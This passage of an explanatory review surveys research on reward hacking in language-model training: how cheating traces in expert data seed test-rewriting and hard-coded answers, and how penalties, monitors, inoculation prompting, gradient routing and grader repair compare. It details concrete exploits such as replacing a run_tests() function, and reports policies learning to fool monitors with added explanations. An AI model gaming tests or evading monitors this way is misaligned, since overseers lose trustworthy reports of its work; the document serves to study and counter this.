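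A filter like this uses the proxy reward, so it removes honest failures and keeps successful cheats, which can raise the proportion of cheats in the data. Suppose a teacher attempts 100 hard problems, solves 10, passes 5 by cheating and honestly fails the other 85. Cheats make up 5 percent of its responses but a third of those that pass. The effect was small in Countdown-Code because nearly all of o4-mini's responses passed, but it would be larger on harder problems.

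Researchers commonly filter expert data with the same answer checker that later supplies the reward, as Yan and colleagues did with their collection of maths solutions. If such a checker has a loophole, solutions that exploit it can enter the expert data, and the same exploit can receive full reward in training.

### What 190 cheats did

The six models that had resisted hacking now trained on the 15,599 traces for five epochs before the same reinforcement learning. They hacked almost never at the start of that stage, but most of them did not stay that way. These are the results for five of the six:

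| Model | GRPO alone | SFT on the traces, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No hacking | 96% in the final test |
| Qwen3-8B | No hacking | 80–90% at its peak |
| Llama 3.2 3B | No hacking | Under 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | No hacking | Under 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No hacking | Near zero |

The 96 percent is for a model that always picks its most likely next token. With ordinary random sampling, the rate was 85 percent.

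GRPO's comparison of responses within a group may explain why so few cheats can matter. If a model reproduces the cheats at the 1.2 percent rate in its training data, about 9 percent of groups of eight contain at least one. The model also learned from the traces to cheat when it was stuck, which is when a cheat is most likely to be the only response in its group that passes and so earn the largest advantage.

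Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also seems to have learned a particular exploit from the traces. When it hacked, it almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack from GRPO alone, never touched the test and always changed the target. The two models differ in size, so the comparison isn't clean. In one puzzle, both had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, which can be done as 83 − 96/6 − 10. The larger model wrote that an exhaustive search of simple combinations had failed, then made the test return true. The smaller model suggested that the problem might contain an error and changed the target to 175.

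### More cheats in the same amount of data

To test whether the smaller models had resisted because they saw too few cheats, Khalifa and colleagues trained three models of about 3 billion parameters on each of three sets of 2,000 traces, with cheats making up 5, 10 or 20 percent. Llama 3.2 3B ended up hacking in about 80 percent of responses with all three sets, but it reached that rate more slowly with fewer cheats. With 5 percent cheats, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at hacking in about 19 percent of responses and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40 percent. With 10 or 20 percent cheats, both reached 45 to 52 percent.

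The share of cheats in the expert data seems to matter more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B hacked at least four times as often after training on the 5 percent set, which contained only 100 cheats, as it did after training on the full data, which contained about 190. The full data also contained far more honest solutions, which may have reduced hacking by making the model better at the puzzle.

The 20 percent set needed 400 cheats, about twice as many as the filtered data contained, and the paper does not say where the rest came from. The rates depend heavily on the training set-up. With the same share of cheats as the 10 percent set, Damani and colleagues' version of Qwen2.5-3B ended with a rate above 96 percent.

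### From the puzzle to ordinary programming

Khalifa and colleagues next tested three of the trained models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. They showed each model up to three tests per problem and hid the others. Another language model then checked the solutions that passed the visible tests for cheating, such as code that just returns the expected outputs, but did not count ordinary bugs.

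The share of passing solutions that cheated rose from 3 percent for the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 38 percent after both stages of training. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B it rose from 4 to 41 percent, but the contaminated data may not be the cause, because that model also learned to hack the puzzle without them. Qwen3-8B was still at 3 percent after supervised training and reached 17 percent only after reinforcement learning. On harder LeetCode problems, the three models finished between 10 and 14 percent. The judge's agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial, so the lowest rates are uncertain, but errors by the judge are less likely to explain the large increases.

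In the puzzle, the 7-billion-parameter model had learned to rewrite the test, but on HumanEval, models mostly hard-coded the answers to visible tests. The training had therefore encouraged cheating more generally. This means a few cheats on one kind of task can affect behaviour on tasks where none of the expert solutions contain cheats.

### Removing the cheats

Khalifa and colleagues also used the exact check to remove every cheat from the traces, then repeated both stages of training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hacking stayed near zero throughout the reinforcement learning, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of the remedies they compared. Since the model's hacking rate had reached 96 percent with the cheats included, this is strong evidence that the hacking originated in the contaminated data.

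Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not hack under GRPO alone, so its result with the cleaned traces is not evidence that clean expert data protect a model that would otherwise hack. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct would have been a better test, since it hacked in about 60 percent of responses after GRPO alone, but Khalifa and colleagues did not train it on the cleaned traces.

Supervised training may have reduced cheating even when 5 percent of the traces cheated. After training on that set, Qwen2.5-3B's cheating rate levelled off at about 19 percent, well below the 60 percent without supervised training. The honest traces may have made the model so much better at the puzzle that cheating added less to its reward. But the two figures come from separate experiments that were not designed to be compared, and Damani and colleagues found a much higher rate, which is another reason not to rely on them.

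Developers can penalise cheats during reinforcement learning instead of cleaning the data. Khalifa and colleagues tried reducing the reward for a hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. All three penalties brought hacking below 20 percent, the largest worked best, and the true reward recovered and kept rising. On HumanEval, increasing the penalty reduced the share of passing solutions that cheated from 38 to 15 percent. Instructions not to touch the test suppressed hacking faster, but the stricter wording reduced the true reward to zero.

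How much a penalty helps depends on the other responses in the group. Suppose one response solves the puzzle, another cheats and the other six fail. The standard formula gives the cheating response an advantage of +1.38 if it earns a reward of 0.75, but only +0.28 if it earns 0.25. If the cheating response is the only one that passes, its advantage is the same with or without the penalty. The formula would have cancelled the reduced reward in Damani and colleagues' method in the same way. Penalties that leave some reward for cheating therefore depend on the model often finding honest solutions, as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could.

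### Contaminated data in a joint loss

In all these runs, the expert data dropped out once reinforcement learning began. With a joint loss, the cheats would stay in the objective along with the honest solutions. The two-response calculation from the theory section can be extended to this case. If a share $c$ of the expert examples are hacks, training maximises

$$pD + w\big[(1-c)\log(1-p) + c\log p\big]$$

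where $p$ is the probability of hacking, $D$ is the extra reward for it and $w$ is the weight on the expert data. The best $p$ is the positive solution of

$$Dp^2 + (w-D)p - wc = 0$$

With clean data and $D = 0.5$, a weight of 0.5 on the supervised term removes the hack entirely. If 1.2 percent of the expert examples are hacks, the same weight leaves $p$ at about 0.11, and doubling the weight still leaves it at about 0.023. No weight can bring $p$ below 0.012, because at that point the supervised term no longer pushes it down.

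This assumes that every prompt has the same share of hacks. In practice, a teacher cheats mostly on the problems it can't solve, so $c$ could be far higher on hard prompts, where honest attempts rarely succeed and $D$ is also larger.

### Honest answers can still teach hacking

Removing every cheat from the expert data might not be enough, because a model learns more from examples than whether to answer honestly. In *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (2024), Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on high-scoring answers to several kinds of multiple-choice question. GPT-4 had written the answers under instructions to seek approval. On other kinds of question, the fine-tuned model hacked 1.3 to 2 times as often as the better of two comparison models. About half of its training prompts offered a chance to hack, a far larger share than in most real training.

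The comparison models are more relevant to expert data. One received no extra training, while the other trained on answers that GPT-4 had written under instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless. In most settings, training on these honest answers also made hacking more common than no extra training did. The researchers suggested that fine-tuning on almost anything may weaken a model's safeguards, and that the model may have become better at understanding this kind of question. The hacks were very easy, so the result may not extend to harder ones, but it shows that honest demonstrations don't always reduce hacking.

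In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so a program could pass all the tests only by treating the faulty one as a special case. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and with this prompt it hacked 28 percent of the time. The researchers generated ten responses per problem, kept only honest solutions, and fine-tuned the same model on 146 of them with the system prompt removed.

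After training on honest solutions with the system prompt removed, the model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the system prompt during training, the same solutions made hacking rarer. The reasoning before the answers appears to explain the difference. In half of the reasoning traces the model mentioned the tests, in 32 percent it said it intended to pass them, and in 20 percent it pointed out that a test was wrong. In one trace, it noticed an incorrect test for a function that finds the smallest of three numbers, considered adding a conditional to get around the problem, and then wrote the correct function. Training on this reasoning without the prompt that had provoked it taught the model to think about special-casing unprompted.

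The same examples raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with. For each model, removing the system prompt during training led to more hacking than keeping it. Azarbal and colleagues did not test whether the effect disappears when the examples leave out the reasoning, which would have helped identify the cause. They studied one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and said this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. It could still affect expert data, for example if a developer asks a teacher model to pass the tests at all costs and then trains on its honest solutions without that instruction.

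Sometimes the problem is even harder to see in the text. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes student models that picked up unsafe behaviour from a teacher's records even after filtering. The filtered records showed milder actions than an unbiased model's records, so a student that copied the visible choices should have become more cautious. A simple classifier based on word counts could still perfectly distinguish the teacher's filtered records from the unbiased model's. The paper raises the possibility that no particular passage is responsible for the transfer, because training on a teacher's output may move the student's parameters as a whole towards the teacher's.

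### Documents about hacking

Training text can affect reward hacking even when it contains no examples of tasks. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reported preliminary work at Anthropic that preceded MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments with synthetic documents. The researchers trained pretrained models on one of two sets of invented documents, neither of which demonstrated a hack. One set described Claude as a model that often hacks rewards, and the other described it as a model that never does.

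On requests that invited some form of hacking, such as writing a highly persuasive review of a phone, the largest model's hacking rate rose from 4.7 to 9.1 percent after training on the documents that described hacking, and fell to 3.5 percent after training on the others. The rate for Haiku, a smaller model, rose from 4.1 to 7.2 percent or fell to 2.9 percent. Two of the other models each showed only one of these two changes. Some of the criteria were vague enough that an innocent response could count as a hack, so the changes are more informative than the rates.

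Test tampering was very rare. After brief training on answer format, Haiku tried to overwrite the test function in 0.09 percent of coding responses if it had been trained on documents saying that Claude hacks, compared with 0.02 percent without any documents. More realistic training afterwards brought both successful and attempted overwrites back to about zero, but this may have concealed a lasting effect of the documents. In another experiment, models reasoned very little about how to earn reward after supervised training. When Hu and colleagues then trained these models with reinforcement learning that encouraged hacking, those first trained on documents about a hacking Claude reasoned about reward much more than the others.

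The documents about an honest Claude could supplement expert data, since they lowered hacking even though they contain no task solutions. But the reduction was small and disappeared after ordinary supervised training. Hu and colleagues used an unusually large amount of text, more than 90 million tokens in each set, and found that the training made models somewhat less capable.

### What it takes to clean expert data

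The most reliable way to remove cheats is to run a true check on every example, which only has to be done once, before training. Khalifa and colleagues needed to check 15,599 traces, whereas using the true reward during reinforcement learning would have meant checking well over 100,000 responses. A developer can therefore use a much slower check for expert data, such as a large hidden test suite, than for a reward. But most tasks lack an exact check like the one for Countdown-Code, and a hidden test suite can have loopholes too. A check of the answers would also have accepted all of Azarbal and colleagues' honest solutions.

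A human reader can catch cheats that an automatic judge misses. Azarbal looked through many of the examples by hand and found two or three special-cased solutions that a language model had labeled honest. That is between 1 and 2 percent of the set, about the same share of cheats that was enough to seed hacking in Countdown-Code. Reading 146 short programs is manageable, but reading the 15,599 traces at two minutes each would take about 520 hours. Checking only a sample would leave the cheats outside it in the data, and at a contamination rate of 1.2 percent, someone would have to read about 250 traces to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one.

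Labelling only some of the hacks doesn't help much either. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) includes an experiment in which half of the training examples are hacks and a fifth of those are labelled. Removing the labelled hacks would still leave a set that is about 44 percent hacks.

The newest approach looks at how an example would change the model instead of what it says. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, start from the idea that a model which copies a leaked answer computes differently from one that works the answer out, even if both write plausible reasoning. Their method inserts small sets of extra weights into the five layers that change the model's internal representation most. For each response $y$ to a prompt $x$, it calculates the gradient $g(x,y)$ of the SFT loss with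 respect to those weights. A fixed random matrix $M$ compresses the gradient, and the result is scaled to length 1:

$$F(x,y) = \frac{M\,g(x,y)}{\|M\,g(x,y)\|}$$

This vector is the response's fingerprint. A standard clustering algorithm divides the fingerprints into two groups, and an expert inspects the 16 responses nearest the centre of each to decide which group contains the hacks. (The experiments used strong language models in place of a human expert.) If $d_h$ and $d_c$ are a fingerprint's squared distances from the centres of the hacking and clean groups, its hacking score is

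$$S = \frac{e^{-d_h}}{e^{-d_h} + e^{-d_c}}$$

The researchers tested the method on maths and coding problems with planted hints and on multiple-choice logic questions, where a model can earn reward by guessing. They measured detection by F1 score, which accounts for both missed hacks and false alarms. The method scored about 80 percent on the logic and coding tasks. TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short to see how early the model can give the rewarded answer, scored about 60 percent. A language model that read the reasoning scored about 40 percent on logic and 10 percent on code.

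They then used the fingerprints to clean training data. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking took over, sampled new responses from the model, and kept those with correct final answers. After filtering out suspected hacks, they fine-tuned the model on the rest. The table gives accuracy in percent, measured on maths and code by whether a correct answer survives a misleading hint:

| Training | Maths | Code | Logic |
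|---|---|---|---|
| Model when reinforcement learning stopped | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Reinforcement learning continued | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuned after filtering with TRACE | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuned after filtering with fingerprints | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the loophole | 48.4 | 36.5 | not tested |

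Filtering with fingerprints gave the best result on all three tasks, but on maths and code the results were still much worse than when the loophole had never existed. On maths, 88 percent of the responses it selected passed a test for genuine solutions, compared with 71 percent for TRACE. The 12 percent that failed is about ten times the share of contaminated data that made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hack in Countdown-Code. Wang, Pham and colleagues did not resume reinforcement learning with the loophole after fine-tuning, so they could not see whether the remaining hacks would spread again.

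The method also needs a reasonable mix of hacks and honest responses. It detected hacks less well once they made up more than 90 percent of responses, because the clustering algorithm tends to produce groups of similar size. It would probably also struggle when hacks are very rare. At a contamination rate of 1.2 percent, both groups could consist almost entirely of honest solutions, and the expert might find no hacks among the 32 responses they inspect.

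## How other protections compare

Cleaning expert data takes a reliable check or many hours of reading, and developers could put that effort into another protection. Some methods lower the reward for suspicious responses, and others change how the network learns from its rewards. A developer who finds the loophole can also close it.

### Penalising or discarding detected hacks

A *monitor* is a program or model that flags responses as hacks. Developers can subtract a penalty from the reward of flagged responses, or use *screening*, which leaves those responses out of the update. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, compared the two by training Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with the same loophole as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, where the model can replace the `run_tests()` function that grades it. They ran each setup three times, for 200 steps each. Without protection,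 the model learned to hack within about 100 steps in every run, and the final models hacked in 79 percent of responses to new problems.

With a perfect monitor, which used the real tests, hacking stayed near zero under penalties and reached 0.9 percent under screening. Both methods also produced models that were better at solving problems than a model trained without the loophole. But anyone who has such a monitor already has the true reward and could train on that.

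The more realistic monitors were a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activations, and a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, that read the responses. With the probe, hacking stayed at zero in all three penalty runs, but the model learned to hack in one of the three screening runs. With the judge, it learned to hack in two of the three screening runs. The judge's penalties gave some protection, but whether the judge was used for penalties or screening, the model learned less about coding than it did with the probe.

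A penalty can fail even when the monitor is usually right. In this benchmark, a response earned 0.5 for correctly formatted code and another 3 for passing, and lost 3 if the monitor flagged it as a hack. The researchers simulated a monitor with 90 percent accuracy by flipping correct labels at random. The 90 percent of hacks that were flagged earned 0.5 each and the rest earned 3.5, for an average of 0.8. A wrong answer earned only 0.5, so hacking still earned more reward on problems the model couldn't solve, and it became the dominant behavior in one of the three runs. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average to −0.1, but it would also have punished honest solutions more heavily when they were flagged by mistake.

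In some runs, the model seemed to exploit the monitor's errors. In one, responses grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much less accurate on long responses. In the runs that ended in hacking, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points during training.

### The benchmark with ten runs

A workshop paper by the same researchers, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), added a medical task and called such interventions a viable path. In their larger study, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran each version of the coding experiment ten times, for 400 steps. But this time most runs with a probe or judge penalty learned to hack. Compared with the original model, the final models solved slightly fewer problems when trained with the probe penalty, and only slightly more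 with the judge penalty.

One likely reason is that the new monitors had no information about the loophole. The earlier probe had trained on examples of it and the earlier judge's instructions described it, but the new probe trained on other kinds of data and the new judge had only a general description of reward hacking. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three unprotected runs, it suppressed hacking again.

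The policy also learned to evade the monitors. During training with the judge, the share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5 to 29 percent, and these explanations made the judge slightly more likely to miss a hack. Three other judges not used in training also became much less accurate on these responses. Simulated monitors with random errors did at least as well as real monitors of similar accuracy, because random errors contain no pattern to exploit. Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking, but at the strongest setting 40 percent of the probe runs ended up giving only wrong answers.

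Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. When Wong and colleagues raised the starting success rate on the training problems from 20 to 49 percent, 60 percent of unprotected runs learned to hack, compared with all of those on the harder problems. Hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Continuing the easier runs to 800 steps changed the results little, so the easier problems probably did more than briefly delay hacking.

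Expert data could support a monitor by teaching the model to solve more problems, which could make an imperfect penalty sufficient, though nobody in these experiments tried it. In the example above, a hack still earned a reward of 0.8 on average. Wong and colleagues estimate that an honest attempt earned about 1.25 when 35 percent of attempts succeeded, after allowing for mistaken penalties. By the same arithmetic, an honest attempt earns more than a hack on average once more than about 20 percent of honest attempts succeed. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so it would still reward hacking on problems that the model never solves.

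Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems with more sensitive monitors, and used a stronger judge where the monitor was a judge. In a medical chat task, where the model could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the judge reduced hacking by 23 percentage points, to the level of training without the loophole, without hurting performance. In a task where the model could invent facts for a biography, the judge reduced hacking by 86 points, but a probe reduced it by only 9. Overall, they still concluded that no intervention fully removed hacking without affecting performance.

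### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting allows the model to hack during training but is meant to keep the habit from carrying over to ordinary use. The training prompt asks for the hack or says it is acceptable, and developers remove that prompt afterwards. In one version, from *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the prompt says that hacking helps developers test their environments and counts as aligned behaviour. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that inoculation prompting moves the trigger for the bad behaviour outside the prompts that the model normally sees.

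In *Steering RL Training*, results varied widely between runs. Some models rarely hacked once the prompt was removed, while others had almost fully learned to hack. The prompt that protected best described the loophole explicitly, which developers can do only if they know about the loophole, and it also reduced coding performance the most. Zhao and colleagues' models, trained with the same loophole, still hacked often after inoculation.

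Inoculation prompting worked much better in Countdown-Code. Khalifa and colleagues added a sentence about the loophole to the training prompt for two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Both hacked almost every time with the sentence and almost never without it. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic's risk reports describe using the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The same paper cites evidence that statements resembling an inoculation prompt can bring back the misconduct, even if they mean the opposite.

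### Gradient regularisation and variations on the KL penalty

A flawed reward may have sharp peaks, where a small change in a response produces a large change in its score. If true quality changes more gradually, such a peak probably reflects an error in the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to steer training away from these peaks by maximising

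$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2$$

$J$ is the average proxy reward, $\nabla J$ is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the regularisation. The second term is large where the reward changes steeply. To reduce this term, the algorithm calculates the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, and calculates the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows how the steepness is changing. In one experiment, this more than doubled the time for each update, but generating the responses took far longer than the update did, with or without the regularisation.

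In their clearest test, a small language model judged answers to school maths problems, with the correct answer in front of it. An unprotected model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and HTML tags. Ackermann and colleagues report true accuracy, in percent, instead of a hacking rate:

| Training | 0.5B model, average of three runs | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no regularisation | 20.7 | 1.9 |
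| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Judge, gradient regularisation | 41.0 | 67.8 |
| Exact answer check, gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 |

Gradient regularisation gave the best results with the judge, but an exact check did considerably better. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could also favour a flat but incorrect peak, though they did not observe one. In Deng and colleagues' maths experiment, gradient regularisation only delayed hacking and worked less well than their trusted-direction method. Copying a planted answer may be such a flat peak, because it works on every problem, however the response is worded.

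Ackermann and colleagues also tested a KL penalty whose reference model they periodically replaced with the current policy. On a summarisation task, this raised one model's win rate against reference summaries from 62 to 78 percent, as judged by a larger reward model. The policy can move much further from its starting point with periodic replacement, so staying close to the original model can't explain the gain. On another task, the two larger models did slightly better with an ordinary KL penalty.

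*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies the KL penalty only to the probabilities the model gives to the words of the prompt, not to its responses. With this penalty, hacking stayed below 3 percent on three tasks where it reached up to 100 percent under ordinary training. Persona-preserving regularisation also applies its penalty to something other than the rewarded responses.

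### Discounting responses that resemble shortcuts

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, looked for signs of hacking in the model's internal activations without training a probe on hacks. They wrote 80 pairs of similar sentences in which one sentence described gaming a measure and the other described doing the job properly. None concerned programming. From 60 of the pairs, they calculated the average difference in activations, which gives a "shortcut direction". During reinforcement learning, each response gets a score for how far its activations point that way. If $z$ is the score's distance above the average for its group, in standard deviations, the reward $r$ becomes

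$$r' = r\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\big) \quad\text{if } z > 0$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\alpha$ is 2. Responses with below-average scores keep their full reward. A hack that earns 3.5 and scores one standard deviation above average ends up with about −1.6. An honest solution with that score would lose just as much, so the method depends on honest solutions usually scoring lower. The paper describes taking the score from the last token of the prompt, but that would give every response in a group the same score, so the exact procedure is unclear.

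The loophole was again a replaceable test function on LeetCode problems. The table gives percentages after 200 steps, with accuracy measured after closing the loophole:

| Model | Hacking: unprotected | Hacking: protected | Accuracy: unprotected | Accuracy: protected | Accuracy: trained without loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9 | 24.9 | 1.2 | 12.0 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.9 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
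| Qwen3-4B | 79.0 | 18.1 | 11.5 | 20.1 | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2 | 16.0 | 14.0 | 24.5 | not reported |

Mixing in expert data made hacking much rarer in all four models but did not eliminate it. Penalties from a judge worked almost as well, reducing hacking rates to 31.6 percent for Phi-4-mini and 23.6 percent for Llama. Wu and Tang don't report how many runs they did for the protected models or how much the results varied, so the advantage of expert data over the judge could be due to chance.

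Their unprotected runs also show that an early drop in hacking can be misleading. Five runs of each of the first two models followed the same pattern. The models immediately tried to rewrite the tests, but their solutions failed the tests they wrote. Between about steps 10 and 25, they mostly attempted honest solutions. They then returned to hacking, with tests that only printed results and always passed. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, successful hacking began sooner. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking, but Llama did.

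### Collecting the hacks in a removable part of the model

When a monitor's flags change the reward, training favours the hacks the monitor misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* avoids this by leaving the reward unchanged. The researchers add two sets of neurons, a retain adapter and a forget adapter, to a frozen model. Unflagged responses update both adapters, while flagged responses update only the forget adapter, which the researchers delete after training. They also train the retain adapter by itself on tasks with no loophole, so that the model still works after the deletion.

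In one of their toy tasks, a model answers questions such as what colour a banana is and gets extra reward for including "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor detects all of these words except "indeed". When flagged responses were penalised, the model learned to use "indeed" consistently. Gradient routing left the reward for flagged responses unchanged, so the reward did not favour the undetected word.

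The main test used Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code, after supervised training on Khalifa and colleagues' contaminated traces. The monitor detected only one kind of hack, rewriting tests so that they passed trivially. Penalties eliminated that hack, but the model learned to remove one of the test's checks in about 26 percent of responses. A developer relying on the monitor would have concluded that the hacking had stopped. With gradient routing, the model used the detectable hack in up to 38 percent of responses before the deletion and hardly hacked at all afterwards. It also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it had before reinforcement learning. These figures are averages over eight runs with gradient routing and three with penalties.

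The other hacks may never have developed because the detectable one already earned the reward, leaving little to gain from finding another. This depends on the monitor catching a hack the model readily learns. If the forget adapter learns nothing that also applies to undetected hacks, deleting it may not remove them. If the model produces only hacks during training, it has no honest solutions to learn from. Some skills needed for honest work may also end up in the forget adapter and be deleted with it.

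Gradient routing may also reduce the damage from contaminated expert data. In the paper's supervised experiment, most of the hacks in the training data were unlabelled, yet the model trained with gradient routing hacked on none of 99 test tasks, even when prompted to hack. A model trained on perfectly filtered examples hacked on about 30 percent. Both models solved about the same share of tasks, but each method had only one run. Without such a prompt, models trained with most of the methods hacked on fewer than 5 percent of tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence about ordinary use.

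### Repairing the grader

All these methods leave the faulty grader in place. Repairing the grader removes the reward for the exploit, which is what causes the hacking. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting a model's access to the unit tests is generally simpler than intervening in its activations. In *Steering RL Training*, models trained without the loophole almost never hacked.

Closing one loophole may leave others open. If the grader defined `run_tests()` after running the model's code, that code could no longer replace the function. But it could still exit before the tests ran or return an object that counts as equal to anything, as in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments. Running the code in a separate process and comparing plain values would stop those exploits, but a program could still pass by handling only the tested inputs. More tests would make this harder but wouldn't cover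 every possible input. For tasks such as medical advice, no program can check the answers exactly, and a better judge will still make some mistakes.

Someone also has to notice the flaw, and Anthropic's review of its own environments missed some. Fixing a flaw doesn't undo what the model has already learned, so developers may have to return to an earlier version of the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

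### The protections side by side

Few of the figures from these studies are directly comparable. *Steering RL Training* used the same loophole and test problems for penalties, screening and inoculation prompting, so its figures can be compared with one another, although chance could have affected them considerably because each method had only three runs. Its successor used different monitors and more test problems. Zhao and colleagues' KL results and Wu and Tang's results for Qwen3-4B involve the same model and nearly the same loophole, but differ in test problems or training settings, so their absolute rates can be compared only roughly.

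The gradient routing results in Countdown-Code can be compared with the penalty results from the same paper, but not with those of Khalifa and colleagues, who used a different model and a check that caught every hack. Ackermann and colleagues report accuracy, which can't be compared with any of these hacking rates.

The column on the true reward refers only to its use in training. Choosing any method's strength and checking whether it worked still require a sound grader.

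| Protection | Needs a hack detector | Needs clean examples | Needs the true reward | Works on an unknown loophole | Cost in performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean expert data in a joint loss | No | Yes | Only to check the examples | Untested; depends on coverage and weight | Large constant weights lowered maths accuracy |
| Ordinary KL penalty | No | No | No | Sometimes, if the reference model rarely hacks | Removed most of the accuracy gain in Zhao and colleagues' runs |
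| Penalties or screening | Yes | Yes, to train a probe; not for a judge | No | Unreliable | From almost none to most of the gain |
| Inoculation prompting | No | No | No | Partly; the best prompt described the loophole | Highest with the most protective prompt |
| Gradient regularisation | No | No | No | Sometimes; only delayed use of planted answers | Accuracy rose in Ackermann and colleagues' tests |
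| Shortcut direction | No, but needs paired sentences | No | No | Possibly; tested on one kind of loophole | Almost none when there was no loophole |
| Gradient routing | Yes, but it can miss some hacks | No, but a clean training task helps | No | Sometimes, if the detector catches another hack | Sometimes higher than with penalties |
| Repairing the grader | No, but someone must find the flaw | No | No, but brings the proxy closer to it | No | None expected; takes staff time |
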